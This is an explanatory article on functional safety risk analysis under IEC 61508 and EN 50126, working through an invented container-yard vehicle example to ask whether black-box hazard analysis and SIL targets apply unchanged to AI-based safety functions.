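# Black-box risk analysis in functional safety and its use for AI-based safety functions

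## Functional safety and the two meanings of "black box"

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as the interlock that stops a press while a hand is inside it or the signalling that keeps two trains apart. Engineers first work out how a machine could harm people and how much that risk must be reduced, and then decide how to build the protection. In the first phase they treat the system as a black box, considering its boundary, its functions and the consequences if those functions fail, but not its interior. Machine learning is now used in cars, trains and factories, and this approach suggests that the risk analysis should come out the same whether programmers wrote the inside of a system or a training procedure fitted it to data.

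*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) states that, for hazard analysis, any control system is "considered as a black box anyway". Braband and Schäbe, who work for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, conclude that analysts can use their existing methods to work out how dependable a system must be, even if it contains artificial intelligence (AI). They add that the rules for checking afterwards that the system is that dependable may have to differ. The scope of their claim therefore depends on where the hazard analysis ends and the checking begins.

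### The vocabulary of IEC 61508

Most of the field's terms come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), from which the car industry and others have derived their own standards. The standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The equipment under control is the machine, vehicle or plant that poses the hazard, and a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state of that equipment with respect to one specific hazardous event.

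Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context. IEC 61508 ties it to the current values of society, while the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 without changes, ties it to the current state of the art. The difference matters because a learned component could be the best on the market and still leave more risk than the public will accept.

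Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, illustrates these terms with people crossing a busy road. He treats the flow of traffic as the equipment under control because the cars endanger the pedestrians. The drivers are already a kind of control system, since they mostly obey signals and try not to hit anyone. The main hazard is that moving traffic and pedestrians are about to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. The safety function is roughly the negation of this hazard, which is to keep pedestrians and moving vehicles apart in time or in space. Traffic lights, a footbridge, an underpass or a bypass would all achieve this, and the definition of the function does not favour any of them.

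### Sixteen phases, five of them analysis

The current edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases. The first five are analysis: concept, overall scope definition, hazard and risk analysis, overall safety requirements, and the allocation of those requirements. Phases 6 to 8 are planning. Phase 9 is the detailed specification of the electronic safety system, phase 10 is its realisation (design and building), and phase 11 covers other protective measures. The remaining phases cover installation, validation, operation, modification and decommissioning.

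For Fowler's road, the analysts begin phase 1 by studying the types of vehicle, traffic flow at different hours, sight lines, nearby schools and hospitals, and the age and mobility of pedestrians. In phase 2 they set the scope of the analysis, for instance by excluding collisions between vehicles. In phase 3 they identify the hazards, the events that lead to them, and either the risk or the consequences. In phase 4 they specify the safety function and its target, which is either an amount of risk reduction or a maximum rate for the hazardous event. They can use several quantitative or qualitative methods to find the hazards and set the target. The analysis doesn't distinguish between a light-controlled crossing and a footbridge until phase 5, when the analysts decide which measure will meet which requirement.

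The black-box phase depends on later phases more than the numbering implies. When engineers allocate targets in phase 5, they do not yet know the technology, so they cannot show that two protective systems will fail independently. Fowler concluded that any results at this point are tentative until they are confirmed in phase 10. This ordinary difficulty arises even at a pedestrian crossing with no learned components.

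### Safety integrity levels

The target is usually a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required dependability. Each grade has two numerical bands. For low-demand functions, such as an emergency shutdown that acts at most once a year, the band specifies the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it specifies the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

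| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand (low demand) | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A function that just meets SIL 1 may fail on nearly one demand in ten. At the other end of the scale, a rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour is about one failure in 11,400 years of continuous operation.

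A SIL is a requirement on a safety function. The term "SIL 3 sensor", which suppliers use, properly means only that the sensor can support functions up to SIL 3. This helps the claim at issue, because a SIL can be specified for a function without describing its parts.

A SIL also doesn't measure whether the function removes enough risk when it works perfectly. Fowler insisted on this point and thought that railway and air traffic practice had neglected it. If the lights at the crossing never fail but give people eight seconds to cross, an elderly person who needs fifteen is still in danger, even though no component has broken. Road-vehicle engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and it matters a good deal for learned components.

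### Random and systematic failure

A random failure happens at an unpredictable time because hardware degrades, as when a relay contact burns or a capacitor dries out. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will fail, but they can observe thousands of them, estimate a failure rate and compare it with the bands above. They can also install two relays where one would be enough, since two will seldom wear out in the same hour.

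A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the design, manufacturing process or operating manual, and only a change to the design, process or documentation will remove it. Replacing the part with an identical one usually does not fix it. According to *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, deliberately applying the same conditions can reproduce such a failure, and software bugs are the standard example.

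Software does not wear out. Any fault in a program is present at release and has no effect until some input activates it. Failures in service may look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably, but replaying the same inputs from the same starting state will produce the same failure. Running a second copy of the program gives no protection, because it has the same bug. The standard's users therefore count all software faults as systematic and apply the probabilistic targets only to random hardware faults, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) states explicitly. For software, the SIL determines which measures from the standard's tables developers must take at each step. Nobody measures a failure rate for the code; the assumption is that following the tables will reduce the remaining errors to an acceptable level.

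### Where a learned component gets its behaviour

Nobody writes down the rule that a learned component uses to turn inputs into outputs. Engineers choose a type of model with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, collect examples, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers until a chosen measure of error on the examples is small. The simplest case is fitting a straight line, which has two parameters, to points on a graph. A small neural network has the form $F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\varphi(w_i^{T}x+b_i)$, where $x$ is the input (the pixels of an image, say), $\varphi$ is a fixed curve, and training sets the weights $v_i$ and $w_i$ and the offsets $b_i$; larger networks stack many such layers. The component's behaviour therefore depends on the examples as much as on the engineers. Braband and Schäbe illustrated the danger of this dependence with four small data sets that the statistician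 Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual summary statistics agree for all four to at least two decimal places, yet a straight line suits only the first. The second follows a curve, one stray point distorts the fitted line in the third, and a single extreme point determines its slope in the fourth.

It is unclear whether a learned component's errors should be classed as random or systematic. Once the weights are fixed after training, the same image normally produces the same answer, which suggests that the errors are systematic. Braband and Schäbe nevertheless proposed treating them statistically, because the weights come from a sample of data and are therefore subject to the sample's uncertainty. Under their proposal, the component's errors count towards the allowance for random failures, whereas errors in ordinary software do not.

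The standards committees have so far dealt with AI mainly in rules on how safety functions are built. Part 3 of the 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence / fault correction" among the software techniques and marks it as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe read this as applying to AI that repairs or reconfigures a faulty control system, which would make the system unpredictable, and not to AI that performs the control function itself. On either reading, the entry restricts how a function is implemented and does not change the hazard analysis.

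A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The draft of Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for the classes of AI software already set out in the technical report. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report was written. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. The scope clause posted by BSI, the British standards body, for the new edition covers class I, and also class II when the standard is used with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

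### Two things called a black box

Safety engineers call a controller a black box when they choose to ignore its internals for the time being. This is black-box analysis, a hazard and risk analysis that uses only a system's boundary, its functions and the consequences of their failure. Machine learning researchers use the same term for a neural network that they have looked inside and still cannot understand. A better name for such a network is "opaque model", meaning a learned model whose internal workings people cannot readily interpret.

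Fowler's crossing is an example of black-box analysis applied to a fully transparent system. After assuming a solution with signals, he wrote out the controller's behaviour in full. When a pedestrian presses the button, the traffic signal changes to stop after one set delay, the pedestrian signal changes to go after another, and the sequence continues through the warning and back to the start. Pedestrians and vehicles must never have a "go" signal together. A reader can follow this logic in a few minutes, but the analysts in phases 1 to 4 did not need it and would have identified the same hazard and safety function if they had had it from the start.

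A model can be opaque even when it is not analysed as a black box. Suppose an assessor has to approve a deep neural network that detects people on a railway track. Under the procedure that Braband and Schäbe recommend, the developers disclose the model to her, and she examines its architecture, weights and training data. She may still be unable to explain why the network took one shadow for a person and another for gravel. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls for special care with machine learning in safety functions partly because it is hard to explain why such functions behave as they do and hard to guarantee their performance.

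Learning does not by itself make a model opaque. Braband and Schäbe analysed a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured quantity. It learns two averages and two spreads from samples, then compares each new measurement with a threshold. An engineer can read the whole model and, if the measurements follow the assumed bell curves, calculate how often it will be wrong.

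Opacity therefore does not undermine Braband and Schäbe's claim about the first phase, since the analysts would not look inside the component anyway. It becomes a problem when someone must show that the finished component meets its SIL. Braband and Schäbe considered using a long service record as evidence, which would require 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A single unit would take about 34,000 years to reach the SIL 4 figure. They observed that such totals are hard to reach in practice even with many units running in parallel, and concluded that the assessor has to analyse the model itself.

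## How hazards, accidents and risk reduction are analysed before design

An assessor checks a finished component against a SIL that comes from a series of analyses, which starts before anyone has chosen the component. In an invented example, a container yard runs one unmanned vehicle along a fixed lane between a quay and a warehouse. Workers sometimes step into the lane, and the owner wants a function that stops the vehicle when a person is in its path. One supplier offers a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts it, and another offers a camera with a neural network trained to recognise people. The analysts examine the yard before considering either offer.

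### The boundary and the functions

The analysts first define the equipment under control. Here it is the moving vehicle and the ordinary driving controller that keeps it in its lane and at the right speed. The workers, the road surface, the lighting and the weather belong to the environment.

In the second part of the European railway standard EN 50126, *Railway Applications* (2017), the European electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC tells analysts to leave implementation aside "when possible" and treat the future system as a black box. They judge its functions and hazards only at the boundaries, which are the interfaces between the system and its operating environment.

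The yard vehicle's functions are to carry a container from one end of the yard to the other, follow the lane, keep to the speed limit, stop at the stand and stay still during loading. Stopping for people is a protective function, so it is not on the list yet. Fowler stressed that the hazard analysis at this stage covers the equipment and its ordinary control system without the protective functions, and complained that parts of the transport sector do not understand this. If analysts include the protection from the start, they can't tell how much risk it has to remove.

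They also have to be careful about how reliable they assume the driving controller is. Under IEC 61508, anyone who claims that an ordinary control function fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours must treat that controller as a safety-related system too, and meet all the requirements for one. This stops a company from dismissing most of the risk at the outset by assuming that the controller is highly reliable.

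For this step the analysts use site plans, traffic counts, shift times, and the vehicle's mass, speed and stopping distance. They can measure the stopping distance from the roadside without knowing whether the brakes are hydraulic or electric. They also need to know how people actually behave in the yard. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends risk assessment beyond intended use to reasonably foreseeable misuse, which in a yard would include taking a short cut across the lane or riding on the vehicle.

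### Asking how each function can deviate

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for process plants. A small team under a chair takes one function at a time and combines it with each guide word on a fixed list. For each combination, the team asks whether the deviation could happen and what would follow. Most combinations reveal no hazard, and the team records that. A few entries for the yard vehicle might look like this.

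| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The vehicle does not stop at the stand | It hits the workers waiting to unload |
| More | It travels faster than the limit | People misjudge the time they have to cross |
| Reverse | It rolls backwards | It hits someone behind it |
| Early | It sets off before the loaders have finished | The container falls |
| Other than | It leaves the lane | It enters a walkway |

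In the black-box phase, engineers apply the HAZOP guide words only to functions, so the team needs a list of the system's functions and people who know the site where it will operate. Engineers also run HAZOPs on finished designs, working through each pipe or signal.

Aircraft engineers more often use a functional hazard assessment. For each function, they ask what happens if it is lost, if it works incorrectly, and if it acts when it shouldn't, and they grade the severity of each outcome for each phase of operation. Once the analysts have named the protective function, they can assess it in the same way. If the stopping function is lost, the workers face the same risk as they would without it. If it acts when the lane is empty, the vehicle brakes hard for no reason and may throw its load, a danger that the function itself introduces.

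Fowler put this distinction into an equation:

$$\delta R_{\text{actual}}=\delta R_{\text{max}}-\delta R_{\text{corrupt}}-\delta R_{\text{loss}}$$

Here $\delta R_{\text{max}}$ is the risk reduction that the function would give if it never failed, $\delta R_{\text{loss}}$ is the part of that reduction lost when the function fails to act, and $\delta R_{\text{corrupt}}$ is the new risk from wrong or spurious action. If the lights at a crossing never fail but change too soon, $\delta R_{\text{max}}$ is too small.

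Guide words are only one way to identify hazards. An earlier draft of the railway standard, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2012), listed empirical and creative identification methods under separate headings. Checklists and accident records are empirical, while HAZOP is creative because it depends on the team's imagination. Most analysts would want both, since a checklist contains only what has already gone wrong.

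### From the hazardous event to its accidents

One hazard can lead to different accidents, and the surroundings determine which one occurs. CENELEC gives the example of a train that moves when it should not. This may result in a collision if the train is already running too fast, or people may fall while boarding if it is standing in a station. The hazard at the boundary of the train is the same in both cases.

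Analysts trace these endings with an event tree. They start from the hazardous event, ask a series of questions about what happens next, give each answer a probability and multiply the probabilities along each branch. In the yard, the hazardous event is a person in the path of a vehicle that has no stopping function, which is mathematically the same as having one that always fails. Suppose this happens 0.5 times a year, the person fails to get clear with probability 0.1, and a collision is fatal with probability 0.1.

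| Outcome | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The person gets clear | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The vehicle hits the person, who survives | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.045 |
| The vehicle hits the person, who dies | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.005 |

A death would occur in the yard about once in 200 years, and an injury about once in 22 years. A real analysis would set a separate limit for injuries, but this example considers only deaths.

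Analysts estimate the entry rate by observing the yard. The chance of getting clear depends on the vehicle's speed, the sight lines and the space beside the lane, and the chance of dying depends mostly on the vehicle's speed and mass. Fowler noted that avoiding harm depends more on luck in some sectors than in others. Two aircraft can miss each other vertically as well as horizontally, whereas a person in front of a train or truck has fewer ways to escape.

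Engineers often combine the separate diagrams of a hazard's causes and the accidents it can lead to into a bow-tie diagram, with the causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the accidents on the right. The black-box phase covers the right-hand side. The causes have to be analysed later, because a light curtain and a neural network fail to detect a person for quite different reasons.

### How much risk is tolerable

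Whether one death in 200 years is too many is a legal and social question, which engineers answer with one of several principles. In Britain the principle is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the principle to complex models including deep neural networks, defines it as reducing risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a stricter test, under which a risk owner may stop only when further effort would be *grossly* disproportionate to the improvement. The owner may therefore have to spend noticeably more on a measure than its benefit is worth.

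The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") compares a new system with an existing one. If drivers used to steer the trucks in the yard, the unmanned vehicle must be at least as safe overall as those trucks were. One risk may increase if a decrease in another makes up for it. A third principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in developed countries is children between about five and fifteen. A new technical system must not raise that rate appreciably.

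ISO/IEC describes all three as independent of technology and expects the acceptance criteria for an AI system to ultimately agree with them. Their inputs are mortality statistics, the accident record of an older system, and the cost and benefit of available measures. ALARP comes closest to depending on technology, because a new, better sensor can make a further risk reduction practicable. Even then, analysts need to know only the sensor's price and performance.

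Regulators often add numerical limits on risk. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice was converging on a limit of one in a million per year for the risk of death to any member of the public. It also gave a limit of once in 1,000 years for accidents with up to one death. The permitted frequency falls by a factor of 100 each time the death toll rises tenfold, so an accident that kills ten may happen at most once in 100,000 years. The criterion deliberately gives one large disaster more weight than many small accidents, so it allows only a tenth as many expected deaths per year from ten-death accidents as from single-death ones.

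Agreement is much weaker across industries. A table in Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists criteria of one in a thousand per year for the Canadian Dam Association, one in ten thousand for large industrial plants in Britain, and one in a million for American nuclear facilities and new Dutch facilities. The thousandfold spread somewhat overstates their disagreement because these bodies don't all measure the same thing, but an analyst still can't look up a single tolerable risk.

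A limit may apply to one person or to everyone together. For groups, engineers plot an F-N curve, which shows the frequency F of accidents with more than N deaths. Sykora et al. (2018) expected such group criteria to dominate for railway civil engineering structures, because any one person usually spends little time on or under them. Suppose the yard's owner sets a limit of 0.00001 deaths a year for everyone together from this one hazardous event. If the same limit applied to each worker separately, and ten workers shared the exposure equally, the permitted total would be ten times higher.

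This arithmetic needs a finite severity, which a yard vehicle has because its worst case is bounded. For the most capable general-purpose AI models, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would produce an infinite risk. The paper presents ALARP as a way around this problem, but it is hard to see how that would work, since no expense is disproportionate when the potential loss is infinite.

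### Computing the reduction

The risk reduction factor is the risk without the safety function divided by the tolerable risk, and its inverse is the permitted probability of failure on demand (PFD):

$$\frac{0.005}{0.00001}=500,\qquad \text{PFD}\le\frac{1}{500}=0.002$$

The function has to act less than once a year, so the low-demand bands apply, and 0.002 lies in the band for SIL 2.

The owner should write the required failure probability of 0.002 per demand into the contract as well as the grade, because SIL 2 spans a factor of ten and 0.002 is near its strict end. A function that fails on nine demands in a thousand is also within SIL 2, but it would leave 0.000045 deaths a year, four and a half times the limit.

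Analysts sometimes cannot estimate the risk without protection, for example because there is little data on busy railways without signals. They can then set the other kind of target, a maximum rate for the hazardous event, which Fowler considered more practical for transport. In the yard, one unprotected encounter in a hundred is fatal, so a limit of 0.00001 deaths a year allows 0.001 such encounters a year. Railway engineers would state this per hour, as a tolerable hazard rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing 0.001 by the 0.5 entries a year gives a PFD of 0.002 again. Analysts using this method don't need to estimate the total unprotected risk, but they still need the entry rate to calculate the PFD.

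### Allocating it among measures

The owner can spread the factor of 500 across several measures. ISO/IEC lists the order of preference under IEC 61508: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step, after changes such as a slower vehicle or a different footpath and before a warning sign.

Suppose that a fence along the lane cuts entries from 0.5 to 0.05 a year. The risk without any stopping function falls to 0.0005 deaths a year. The stopping function must now reduce the risk by a factor of 50, so it may fail on at most one demand in 50. This is a PFD of 0.02, which falls in SIL 1. The fence itself gets no SIL. CENELEC does not allow SILs to be assigned to non-electronic functions, and IEC 61508 leaves the detailed requirements for such measures to others.

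The fence example also shows why the order of decisions matters under ALARP. Assume, again with invented figures, that the fence costs £20,000 and lasts 20 years, and that society values preventing one death at £2 million. If the yard has no stopping function, the fence prevents 0.0045 deaths a year, or 0.09 over its life, worth £180,000. If a SIL 2 function has already reduced the risk to the limit, the same fence prevents only 0.00018 deaths over its life, worth £360. An owner who buys the electronics first can therefore show that the fence's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. To guard against this, Fowler recommended applying ALARP while analysts are still choosing between options such as a footbridge and a signalled crossing.

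Dividing the requirement between two electronic systems is harder. While their designs are unknown, there is no technical basis for giving one system a factor of 10 and the other a factor of 50. On Fowler's reading of the standard, both systems must also take the higher of the SILs they need unless they are shown to be independent. He found the standard's advice to use "appropriate techniques for the combination of probabilities" of little help.

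The suppliers of the light curtain and the trained camera receive the same requirement. Each device must stop the vehicle when a person is in its path, and may fail to do so on no more than one demand in 500, or one in 50 if the owner builds the fence. The entry rate, the chance of escape, the chance of death and the tolerable limit are the same for both devices because the analysts took all four from the yard and its owner. These values would differ only if people behaved differently around the two devices, for instance by crossing more freely in front of a camera they trusted.

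### Risk graphs and layers of protection

Many companies use a risk graph instead of calculating a risk reduction factor for every hazard. A risk graph is a branching diagram that leads from a few multiple-choice answers to a SIL. Analysts choose a class for the worst likely consequence, how often people are in the danger zone, whether a person could avoid the harm, and how often the unwanted event would occur without the safety function. Car engineers use a related method that rates severity, exposure and controllability.

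A risk graph is quick to use and does not require reliable frequency data, but it hides the tolerable risk. Fowler, citing a note in IEC 61508, explained that such methods go directly from the risk parameters to the SIL, so the required risk reduction is implicit. Someone has to calibrate the graph beforehand by deciding what "rare" exposure means and how much risk each path may leave. A team that uses another company's graph also adopts that company's view of what is tolerable, perhaps without noticing.

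Layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which is common in large chemical plants, makes the numbers explicit. Analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probabilities of the other conditions needed for harm and by the PFD of each existing protective layer. They compare the result with the tolerable frequency, and any remaining gap becomes the requirement for the new safety function. For the fenced yard, the calculation is 0.5 entries a year, times 0.1 for the fence, times 0.1 for failing to get clear, times 0.1 for death. This gives 0.0005 deaths a year and the same gap of 50 as before.

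Analysts can count a layer as reducing risk only if it works when the others fail. Suppose the vehicle also has a loud warning horn. If the horn sounds continuously while the vehicle moves, the analysts may be able to count it as a separate layer. They can't count it if it sounds only when the person detector triggers it, because it would then be silent whenever the detector missed someone. To decide, they need to know where the horn gets its signal, but not how the detector recognises people. However, asking about shared parts is already a step towards design, and here a strict black-box analysis starts to become insufficient.

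### How EN 50126 separates risk assessment from hazard control

The railway standard assigns the outside and inside views of a system mainly to different parties. CENELEC draws the process as an hourglass. The upper half is risk assessment, which is mainly the job of the railway duty holder, such as the company that runs the trains or the tracks. The lower half is hazard control, which is the supplier's job and deals with one specific architecture. The system requirements, the list of hazards with their safety measures, and the safety requirements pass through the neck from the upper half to the lower.

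The duty holder can justify a safety requirement by citing an accepted code of practice, adopting the specification of a comparable reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The yard calculation is an explicit estimate. Using a code or reference system takes less work, but is possible only if someone has already built something similar.

Hazard identification takes place in both halves. The duty holder looks for hazards in the functions, the operation and the environment. The supplier then looks for causes inside the chosen design and for new hazards that the design introduces. CENELEC illustrates the connection with the example of a train that passes a signal at danger and enters another train's route. At the railway level, this is the hazard, and its cause is a braking distance that is too long. At the train level, the long braking distance is the hazard, and its cause is the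 driver braking late or not at all. Each level has its own boundary, and the cause that one team finds becomes the starting hazard for the team below. A supplier of a person detector would therefore receive "misses a person in the path" as its hazard, whatever the detector contains.

Human factors, operating rules and general maintenance rules also belong mainly to the upper half. CENELEC places them there so that the designer can concentrate on internal causes. This works only if the duty holder has done the risk assessment. If it hasn't, a supplier may do it instead, provided that the supplier has documented competence to consider the whole operational context, and the duty holder should still accept the results. The competence condition matters for AI suppliers because a company that trains neural networks may know a great deal about detecting people but very little about how railway staff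 move around a depot at night.

CENELEC qualified the separation by calling for a black box "when possible", and stated in the same clause that a risk assessment should reflect hazards "within the applied technology itself" as well as within the railway operation. If the supplier discovers additional hazards, or needs new operating rules or further outside measures, the duty holder must revise the assessment.

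The 2012 draft already contained the black-box instruction in almost the same words. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the second part of the international railway standard IEC 62278, also defines methods that do not depend on the technology used. It appeared in July 2025, and according to IEC (2025) this was the first time the international series included such safety guidance and methods.

### Weak points with any technology

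If nobody lists a hazard, it gets no safety function, and the later calculations do not reveal the omission. CENELEC does not expect analysts always to identify hazards beyond the limits of current knowledge, and it recommends checking against historical accident records where this seems worthwhile. For a new kind of vehicle, there are few such records. A HAZOP team stops when it runs out of guide words or when nobody can think of anything more, and it cannot prove that its list is complete.

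The frequencies are often guesses. The 0.5 entries a year in the example could come from a yard that recorded one entry in two years. A single event is weak evidence of the underlying rate, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.013 to 2.8 entries a year. With the other figures unchanged, the required reduction factor could be anything from about 13 to 2,800. The low-demand bands no longer apply above one entry a year. The other inputs can change the result just as easily.

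| Change to the unfenced yard | Required reduction factor | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 2 |
| Half of the people fail to get clear, instead of a tenth | 2,500 | 3 |
| One collision in 100 is fatal, instead of one in 10 | 50 | 1 |
| The limit is one death in a million years | 5,000 | 3 |
| The limit is one death in ten thousand years | 50 | 1 |

Sensible people might disagree about each of these changes, and each moves the SIL by one grade. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) recommends treating an estimated risk as a value with a window of uncertainty around it, and notes that regulators often require an argument for confidence in the estimate alongside the safety argument. The paper adds that when an intelligent adversary is involved, the real risk may be much higher than expert judgement suggests. More yard data would not solve this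 problem, because the rate at which absent-minded workers step in front of the vehicle does not predict how often thieves will do so to stop it and take the cargo.

Different methods can also give different answers for the same yard. A LOPA team that works in powers of ten would round 0.5 entries a year up to 1 and get a risk reduction factor of 1,000, which is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A team using a risk graph must decide whether a person could avoid the harm. One assessor might say yes because there is open ground beside the lane, while another might say no because the workers wear ear protection. If the graph gives a tenfold credit for avoidance, this disagreement changes the result by one SIL.

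Fowler called the division of failure rates between safety functions "somewhat arbitrary" at this stage, and observed that common classification schemes spread the target risk evenly over all the causes of failure. An even split can require a human operator to have a lower failure rate than any human could achieve, which is one reason he treated the early figures as tentative.

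## The view that the analysis applies unchanged to learned systems

In the container yard, the light curtain and the trained camera had to meet the same target because the analysts took every number from the yard and its owner. In 2020 Braband and Schäbe argued that this holds for control systems in general. Their argument rests mostly on two diagrams. In the first, sensors send information to an electronic control system, which drives actuators that act on the equipment under control, and the consequences of faulty behaviour determine the SIL. The second diagram is the same except that an unspecified black box replaces the electronic control system. They argue that the box may equally hold an AI system because the inputs to the analysis are unchanged.

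Braband and Schäbe did not list their premises, but the argument seems to need three.

1. The hazards belong to the equipment under control and to the way people use it.
2. The consequences of a fault in the controller depend on its outputs alone, and not on how it produced them.
3. Analysts can state what the function must do before anyone builds it.

**Conclusion:** Analysts can determine the SIL of a learned controller with the methods they already use for a conventional one.

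### Premise 1: hazards belong to the equipment and its use

A robot that lifts patients can drop them. How badly a patient is hurt depends on the height of the fall and the patient's frailty, regardless of whether the robot's grip control was programmed or learned.

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) analyses the risks of unmanned vehicles in a depot from their functions alone, using no information about the inside of the controller. The analysts combined each functional requirement with four guide words (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent) and found eight hazards. They then considered two speed ranges. Below 10 mph, a vehicle stops within 10 metres and hits with little force. Between 10 and 25 mph, it needs more than 10 metres to stop, and an impact at the top speed could kill. They also separated operating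 zones with restricted access from depots where pedestrians may walk anywhere. They used ratings of severity, exposure and controllability to assign an ASIL, which is the car industry's counterpart of the SIL and is graded from A to D.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the words "and its use". A driverless truck is used differently from a truck with a driver, since nobody on board will smell smoke or climb down to look at a shifted load. Analysts who copied the older truck's hazard list would miss this difference. It comes from removing the driver, so a conventionally programmed driverless truck would raise the same questions. The premise therefore holds if the analysts describe the equipment as people will use it once the new controller is in place.

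### Premise 2: consequences depend on outputs alone

If a controller fails to send a brake command, the vehicle hits the person at the same speed whatever caused the failure. For Braband and Schäbe, the SIL of face recognition depends on which functions its result activates. The same mistaken identity would be harmless if the network were sorting holiday photographs but could be fatal if it unlocked the gate to a working robot.

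Some outputs affect safety indirectly. ISO/IEC gives the example of an AI technique outside the safety function that raises or lowers how often the safety system has to act. In the yard, this might be a learned scheduler that sends the vehicle out during shift changes. If the scheduler doubled encounters with workers, the required risk reduction factor would rise from 500 to 1,000. A black-box analysis can capture this effect, provided the analysts put the scheduler inside the boundary.

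The premise is less secure when analysts reduce many outputs to one failure probability. Braband and Schäbe (2022) observed in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* that a learned function that gets one input wrong will get it wrong again, and will probably fail on similar inputs. Suppose that ten workers enter the lane equally often and that two detectors each miss one entry in 500. The first spreads its misses evenly, so each worker's risk of death is one in a million per year. The second misses only one worker, whose dark rain jacket looks like wet tarmac, so his risk is ten times higher. If the owner also limits each worker's risk to one in a million per year, only the first detector is acceptable, although both have a probability of failure on demand of 0.002.

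The analysts can deal with this without examining the system's internals, by setting separate limits for different groups of people or lighting conditions. But they need a reason to consider jackets and lighting, which general knowledge of how image networks fail would give them. The premise is true of the full set of outputs, but a single average does not always describe them adequately.

### Premise 3: the function comes before the design

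The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and studied a driverless regional train, worked in the order that this premise requires. In Siemens Mobility's project report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß describe how the partners derived two tasks from the railway's existing protection goals: detecting people on the track, and detecting objects large enough to endanger the train and its passengers. The partners then developed detectors for each task in turn.

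A description that is good enough for a hazard analysis may still be too vague for training or testing. In a conference presentation, safe.trAIn (2025) named workers, trespassers and playing children as examples of people on the track, and trees, rocks, cars, floods and landslides as examples of heavy obstacles. Both lists were explicitly open-ended. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes specifying an operational domain adequately as challenging, because researchers have not settled how much detail is necessary. The safe.trAIn partners were also writing a standard way to describe operational domains on railways, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. The project was extended by three months, partly because this work took so long and partly because test data arrived late.

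ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers of machine learning functions typically work less from a specification and more from data. This does not defeat the premise, because a hazard analysis does not need a complete rule for recognising a person. The yard calculation used no such rule, just as it did not specify the spacing of the light curtain's beams, which was left to the supplier.

The premise is harder to defend when nobody can say in advance what a system is for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes the same sequence of hazard analysis, safety function and target SIL, but identifies two major limitations in applying such techniques to AI-based systems. Components that keep learning in service are also difficult, because ISO/IEC warns that such systems can acquire entirely new functions. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe mentioned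 that training might continue during operation and did not exclude this from their claim. In 2022, they restricted their discussion to models that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged, because they considered self-learning systems far more complicated.

### Which uses need a SIL

Braband and Schäbe applied the argument to six kinds of use. They expected nursing robots to need a SIL because such robots give medicine and carry patients, and autonomous driving systems to need one because they can cause accidents. They gave no general answer for data processing, speech recognition and face recognition, because the need for a SIL depends on how the result is used and, for speech, on whether there is a safe backup. An error in a dictated letter is only a nuisance, but if a crane's speech recognition fails to recognize "stop", the crane could crush someone unless the driver also has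 a stop button.

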